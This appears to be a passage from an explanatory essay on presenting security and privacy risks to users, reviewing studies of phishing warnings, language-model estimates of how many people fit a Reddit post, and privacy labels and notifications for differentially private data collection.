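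In the control group, 74% of phishing attempts succeeded. When participants saw the address again and only had to confirm that they wanted to continue, similar to the warning pages of many online services, 57% succeeded. With the three tasks, 35% succeeded. For addresses that differed from the real one by a similar-looking character, the success rate fell from 79% in the control group to 17% with the three tasks.

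In another version, participants had to drag parts of the address back into place, and the task allowed only correct placement, but 61% of attacks still succeeded. The researchers conclude that people need help comparing where a link goes with where they want to go. Even an accurate probability doesn't provide that comparison.

The tasks added seven to ten seconds per link and annoyed people somewhat, so Lain and colleagues recommend them only for occasional use where security is important. A detector could be used to decide when they appear, since a probability that would help a reader little may still be very useful for choosing between no warning, a short message and a compulsory task. In a field experiment by Hydari and colleagues with 1,218 employees, a model predicted how far each person would go in dealing with a phishing website, and these predictions guided the warnings. Over three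 months, people who received these warnings made three to six times fewer transactions on phishing sites than the comparison groups.

### What the systematic review leaves open

Carreira and colleagues selected 97 papers on how to explain security to users from 3,485 search results and derived seven recommendations. Designers should attract attention, use icons that people understand, write in clear language, explain security instead of avoiding the subject, adapt the message to the person, adapt it to the situation, and decide what the message is meant to achieve.

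None of these recommendations addresses whether to use numbers or words. The review mentions in one sentence that statistics, though technical, can improve understanding in some contexts. It also notes that technical detail can make a message more credible but harder to understand, and that information about danger can make people more aware but also more anxious. A percentage could plausibly have any of these effects, and which one prevails probably depends on the reader and the figure.

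Many of the studies are also too small or too short to settle the question. Of the 97 papers in the review, 20 were about warnings or notifications and two were about password meters. The user studies had a median of 65 participants, and only one followed people over time. The review found one replication, and about a quarter of the user studies shared their materials. None of the papers focused on children or older adults.

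The lack of long studies is a particular problem for warnings, because people learn from what happens after they ignore one. In the worked example, employees who ignored every warning would find that the message was genuine about two times out of three. They would soon stop trusting a verbal warning that sounds certain, whereas one that gave the risk as 32% would have prepared them for this. That may be the best argument for putting the probability in a phishing warning, but testing it would require showing people the same kind of warning for weeks, rather than ten or twenty times in one sitting.

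### When the designer wants compliance

A phishing warning is designed to keep people away from a page, and *informed consent* describes that aim poorly. Nobody who enters a password on a fake bank page has agreed to the theft, and someone who ignores a warning usually believes it is wrong about whether the page is genuine.

Values do enter through the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that a flagged message is phishing, L the average loss from treating a phishing message as genuine and C the cost of avoiding a genuine one. Heeding the warning is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or in other words if

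p > C / (C + L)

If falling for the attack would cost £500 and a false alarm costs £5 in lost time, the employee should heed any warning with more than about a 1% chance of being right. That includes warnings with a 32% or even a 4.5% chance. At 32%, ignoring the warning makes sense only if the attack would cost less than about twice as much as missing a genuine message.

A correct number could reassure people wrongly. Many readers will correctly take 32% to mean that the message is probably fine, but conclude that they can open it, which doesn't follow. They also need to consider how much they could lose in an attack, and few will do so while clearing their inbox. Designers therefore have a legitimate reason to prefer "Don't enter your password here" to a percentage, since the instruction already reflects how much worse it is to trust a phishing message than to ignore a genuine one.

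But designers and users may disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* reports a field experiment in a ministry whose policy was that staff should report any doubtful email, because the ministry considered a false alarm much less harmful than a successful attack. That policy is sensible for an employer, since a single stolen password can expose colleagues and the public. An employee cannot consent to that risk on their behalf, so it would be wrong to judge the ministry's warnings by whether staff follow their own preferences.

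A person at home may be waiting for a message from a landlord or a hospital. A false alarm could make them lose a flat or miss an appointment, and only they know that. If every warning is worded with equal certainty, they can't weigh that loss against the chance that the warning is wrong. Mail programs and browsers often let users override warnings because detectors make mistakes, and users can better decide when to do so if they know how often the warnings are wrong. *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, a study with 18 people who thought aloud while they handled warnings, treats users' agency as something that a warning's content, placement, timing and friction can affect.

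Warnings about apps are closer to requests for consent. Two people who agree on what an app does with their location can still make different choices, because one values the service more. How close a password warning comes to a request for consent depends on who would be harmed by a break-in. People may reasonably choose a weak password for a recipe website, but a weak password on a work account also puts other people at risk.

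The risk of false reassurance is greatest when a low number appears on something the detector did not flag. In the worked example, 9,707 messages arrive without a warning and 5 of them are phishing, about 1 in 1,900. A mail program could truthfully print that figure on all 9,707, including the 5 the detector missed, so a person who receives a carefully tailored attack would see the same reassuring figure as everyone else.

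Attackers can also exploit a risk score. If a mail program displayed one on every message, attackers could send drafts to their own accounts and rewrite them until the score was low. Victims would then see a reassuring number that the attacker had in effect chosen. This works because a detector's figures describe only the attacks it has processed so far.

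## What has to accompany a number

Many figures in privacy and security messages mislead because they appear without a figure to compare them with. Readers need the base risk of 50% to interpret "52%", and the number of people who received the email to interpret "12 people have reported this email". But adding the missing figure may not be enough. When researchers asked Reddit users to imagine a tool that puts a number on the risk of a post, the most common complaint was a lack of explanation. Users wanted to know who could exploit the details in the post and what they should change.

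### How many people fit a post

People who ask for advice on Reddit usually write under a made-up name, but the details in a post may identify them. A population risk estimate is an estimate of how many people share all of those details. In an example from *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, about 170 million women live in the United States, and about 11 million of them play tennis. Adding the poster's age, her state and the court where she plays would shrink the group much further. The estimate is the k of k-anonymity, except that nobody has a list of the people in the group.

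Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, developed a method by which language models can make such estimates. The model picks out the details and puts them in an order that suits the available statistics. For example, it is easier to find the share of tech workers who are women than the share of women who work in tech. The model then decides which details depend on each other, turns each one into a question, such as what percentage of a town's tech workers are mothers, and answers from what it learned in training. The final step is a multiplication:

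k = population × P(first detail) × P(second detail, given the first) × …

The rate used for the second detail should be the rate among people who share the first. Suppose a town has 1,000 autistic residents, and someone there writes that they are autistic and have social anxiety. One model, without this method, used a general rate of 10% for social anxiety, which would leave 100 people who match. The researchers put the rate among autistic people at 50%, which leaves 500.

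The researchers tested the method on 66 Reddit posts and 40 chatbot conversations for which annotators had worked out the group size from census data and other online sources. The best version came within a factor of five of the annotators' figure 73% of the time. If 500 people fit a post, any estimate from 100 to 2,500 counted as correct. In about 12% of cases the estimate was more than five times too high, which made the text look safer than it was.

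These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. But *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026), which used a simplified version of the method with a newer model, warns that its estimates were not calibrated against real population statistics. When the model had too little information about the population, the software assumed 400 million people, roughly the number of English speakers. A user who saw that figure on a screen would take it as a sign of safety rather than of missing information.

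A tool could at least warn people when an estimate may be unreliable. Zheng and colleagues ran one model five times on each Reddit post. The average of the five estimates was within the accepted range for 86% of posts whose estimates were fairly close together, and for 49% of posts whose estimates varied widely. A notification of "between 100 and 2,500 people" would often reflect the uncertainty better than "500 people".

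### Stories about a privacy tool

In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, 44 US Reddit users read comic strips about people who want to post something but fear being recognised. Emma, for instance, wants advice about an ex-partner who harasses her online. Other characters fear an employer, or strangers who dislike their politics. Each character downloads a tool that highlights revealing details and estimates the risk. The last panel is empty, and participants wrote what happens next.

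The tool came in five designs. One showed the raw value of k, and another showed the number of matching people on a meter. A third showed only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The fourth showed separate risks for different observers, such as people or organisations the character knows, and the fifth showed how much each detail added to the risk. Each participant wrote about three of the designs, which produced 132 stories in total.

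In 98 of the stories (74%), the character became more aware of the risk. In 79, nobody identified the character, but in 18 of these the character had given up on posting. In the other 61, fewer than half of all the stories, the character posted and stayed anonymous. In 55 of those 61, the character had made the post safer with the tool's help. Eleven stories ended with someone identifying the character, and most of the rest left the outcome open.

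Awareness rose in 98 of the 132 stories, and 63 of those 98 described anxiety, worry or similar feelings. In 25 of all 132 stories, the character decided not to post, deleted posts or left Reddit. In one of these, Emma deletes her draft and wonders whether she can ever safely ask for advice online. She knows there is a risk, but not whether changing two details would have reduced it enough, so she loses the help she wanted without making an informed choice.

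Participants imagined these reactions without running the tool on their own posts, and they chose whether Emma's ex recognised her in their stories. The 79 escapes therefore don't show that editing a post protects anyone, and the 74% doesn't measure how often a number would make real users more careful. Before each story, the researchers also asked what the character thought about the risk and what obstacles she met, which encouraged participants to write about both. The stories are more useful as a record of what can go wrong when people read such a number.

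### What readers made of 20 and 100

Seven participants misread the risk, all with designs that contained numbers. When k was 100, one participant thought the post tied the character to her workplace with 100% certainty, and another thought 100 was the highest possible score. Both assumed that a larger number meant more danger, but a larger k means a larger group, which is safer. "100 people" is harder to misread this way than a score of 100.

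Another participant thought that a character with a k of 20 would feel relieved. The researchers say this person mistook "one of 20 people" for a 1 in 20 chance of being identified. That reading is partly right, since a stranger who had all 20 names and knew nothing else would pick the right one 1 time in 20. The mistake was to find this reassuring, because the character feared an employer, who knows much more than a stranger. The participant also quoted the tool as saying that the details matched "only 1 in every 20 people worldwide", which would be about 400 million people. If the comic strip used those words, the designers were at fault.

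One participant raised the problem of base risk unprompted. If a location adds to the risk, they wrote, it matters whether the odds of being identified rise from 3% to 4% or from 60% to 80%. Both are increases of a third. A design that shows the effect of each detail therefore needs a starting point as much as CityCar's percentage did.

The design with three levels of risk avoided numerical misreadings, but its characters often didn't know why their post was risky. One participant thought that a "moderate" risk was already more than the character should accept. No design was significantly more popular than the others, though 46% of the participants who saw the design showing the effect of each detail ranked it first, compared with 12% for the raw value of k.

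### Explanations and suggestions

The researchers recommend that a tool explain how someone might exploit the details and where the estimate comes from, suggest changes that reduce the risk but keep the point of the post, and use everyday language. They drew these recommendations from the stories and did not test a design that follows them.

There is a strong case for naming the possible observer alongside the estimate, because the risk depends on who reads the post. Zheng and colleagues point out that even a k of 1 means only that someone who already knows all the details in the post about a person could identify the writer, not that anyone on the internet could. If 20 people fit Emma's post, a stranger would have trouble picking her out, but her ex probably knows only one of the 20. The estimate also covers only a single post, while some participants worried about clues in a character's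 username, writing style or earlier posts.

Explaining where the estimate comes from may make people trust it less. Participants wondered who had gathered the data and what the software might have missed. A truthful answer would be that a language model estimated the figure from population statistics it learned in training, and that the true number could easily be five times higher or lower. Some users would then ignore the tool, but others would stop treating a rough estimate as a measurement.

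Suggestions matter because in 41 of the 132 stories, the tool revealed a risk but failed to help the characters deal with it. One character removes so much detail that she receives only generic advice. In another story, Emma rewrites her experience as fiction with changed details, and readers still respond to it. A tool could offer alternatives like these, such as "in my twenties" instead of "22", and show how many more people would fit the new description.

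But a suggestion can also lead people to focus on improving the number. In 16 stories, characters kept editing to get the best possible estimate, and in 13 of these they relied on the tool's output instead of their own judgment. With estimates this rough, small improvements mean little. Emma would do better to remove the one incident that only her ex knows about, even if the estimate barely changes.

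As an example of everyday language, the researchers suggest telling people that their details "could narrow your identity down to 20 people" and calling this a moderate risk. The phrase about 20 people is much clearer than "k = 20", but calling the risk moderate has the same problem as "low risk", because how serious the risk is depends on who is looking and what they might do.

### Who can see the data

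When an organisation collects data, people also need to know who could see their exact records. The organisation holds those records under central differential privacy but not under local differential privacy. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to explain this difference to people whose medical records a non-profit wanted for research.

The study began with 24 interviews about metaphors, diagrams and privacy labels, which resemble the nutrition labels on food. The diagrams did worst, and five of the eight people who saw them called them confusing. Two of the four who saw the central version thought that its "privacy barrier" kept hackers out, although the diagram showed the hackers on the unprotected side. A picture can mislead people about who has access, even if icon arrays often help them compare two risks.

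The label is a table with a row for each party that might want the data: people who view published charts, hackers, police with a court order, employees, and partner organisations. Each row shows whether that party might see the person's information with and without the protection. In a survey, 698 people read one of eight explanations of either central or local differential privacy and then answered five true-or-false questions about these parties.

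Readers of the four explanations that included the label gave about one more correct answer out of five than readers of the description of consequences by Xiong and colleagues. The three other new texts brought no significant improvement. Smart and colleagues concede that the label contains the answers to their questions. This is mostly an advantage in a notification, since a patient needs exactly these facts, but the test doesn't show whether readers could reason about a danger that the label omits.

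The label by itself did not increase trust. Adding a short text on how the organisation modifies the data roughly doubled the odds of a higher trust rating, but the effect disappeared when the researchers also added a metaphor. The increase may have been due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons. More trust is also an improvement only if the organisation deserves it. None of the explanations significantly changed people's willingness to share data.

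No version of the label contained a number. The researchers assumed that ε was small and stated that viewers of charts "will not be able to see your information". At ε = 4, that promise would be misleading. The label covers a break-in, and a number could add the strength of the protection. Smart and colleagues leave that combination to future research.

### What experts would put on a label

Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts on differential privacy about what a label should disclose. Besides ε, their suggestions included where the noise is added, how accurate the results are and how simulated attacks turned out. Eight stressed the unit of privacy, which defines whose data, and how much of it, the guarantee covers. One expert considered the guarantee meaningless without it. In one data release, a confusing statement about the unit led even specialist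 researchers to believe that the guarantee was weaker than the publishers had claimed.

Eight of the ten experts who discussed ε thought it was at least somewhat important for the general public. Six of the eight who discussed the unit of privacy thought the same of it, and all three who discussed where the noise is added thought that was important too. But several feared that people would compare the numbers and ignore everything else.

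The public would learn little from ε alone, since even the experts' suggestions for a normal value ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five considered values up to 4 common or ideal, although an observer can become almost certain at ε = 4. Some experts proposed colours or levels such as high, medium and low, but a company would have to choose the thresholds, and the experts did not agree on any.

The interviewers also proposed a label with two layers, a short summary for everyone and technical details behind a link. Ten experts liked this, and two wanted a third layer in between. The idea suits technical readers, who were the study's intended audience. It is riskier for a pop-up, because few of CityCar's participants opened the extra explanations. The first layer should therefore include anything people need to decide.

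Dibia and colleagues drew a prototype with the published settings of a Wikimedia data release, but did not test it. They interviewed only experts, who agreed that it remains an open question how to explain these matters to the public. Their study is therefore better evidence of what is missing from a notification than of what its readers would understand.

### One notification, four versions

The workplace survey studied by Nanayakkara and colleagues is a good case for comparing different notifications. Suppose an employee is considering whether to answer "no" and the company has set ε = 0.5, so an undecided manager can become at most 62% sure of that answer. The company could write:

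1. "We add random noise to the results, so your manager is less likely to work out your answer."
2. "The risk that your manager correctly guesses your answer is at most 62%."
3. "If you skip the survey, 39 out of 100 possible reports will lead your manager to believe you answered no. If you take part and answer no, 61 out of 100 will."
4. The text of version 3, with a grid of 100 small reports beside each sentence, 39 coloured in the first and 61 in the second. Below the grids: "This assumes that your manager is undecided about you and knows everyone else's answers. The survey team can see your exact answer. You can skip the survey or talk to your staff representative instead."

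| Version | Truth | Possible wrong conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Words | True, but equally true at ε = 4 | The risk is negligible, or nobody has the exact answer | Tested in similar words, but not for objective understanding |
| 2. Bare percentage | True only if the manager starts undecided | The survey creates the whole 62% | Not tested at this ε; the CityCar studies tested similar texts with 52% and 53% |
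| 3. Odds | True under the same condition, if the manager also knows all other answers | The company will send out 100 reports | Tested in nearly the same words |
| 4. Odds, icon array and action | True, with its conditions stated | Skipping the survey has no consequences | Odds with icon array tested; the added text and the whole combination untested |

The bare percentage is the worst of the four. Few employees would guess that the manager had a 50% chance of being right without any report. Adding the six words "compared with 50% without the report" would prevent this misreading. The figure would still be wrong for a manager who starts at 20%, where the limit is 29%, or at 80%, where it is 87%.

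The odds in version 3 have the best supporting evidence, because people in the manager study understood such odds far better than sample reports. Nanayakkara and colleagues used 100 as the total in both sentences because people may think 1 out of 10 is a smaller risk than 10 out of 100. They filled the grids from the top, which earlier research had found best for judging probabilities.

But version 3 can badly mislead an employee whose manager is already suspicious. If the manager starts out 80% sure that this employee would answer no, no report at ε = 0.5 can lower that belief below 71%. So all 100 possible reports would leave the manager believing it, whether or not the employee takes part. Such an employee has the most to fear and would learn nothing useful from the figures 39 and 61. Version 4 states the condition, so the employee can at least see that they don't apply.

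Any action the warning suggests has to work in practice. Skipping the survey protects employees only if nobody holds it against them, and the staff representative must be able to keep a secret. If the survey is compulsory, the warning has to compare the second figure with the result of a false answer, as in half of Nanayakkara and colleagues' scenarios. The company would then be telling its staff how much a lie would protect them. An honest alternative would be to let employees leave the question blank.

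Version 4 is also long, at about 70 words. Reading it would take most of the roughly 20 seconds that CityCar's participants spent on their decision. If the company has to shorten it, moving the assumption about what the manager knows behind a link would be safer than moving the sentence about the survey team, because an employee who doesn't know that colleagues on that team can read the exact answer may worry about the manager instead.
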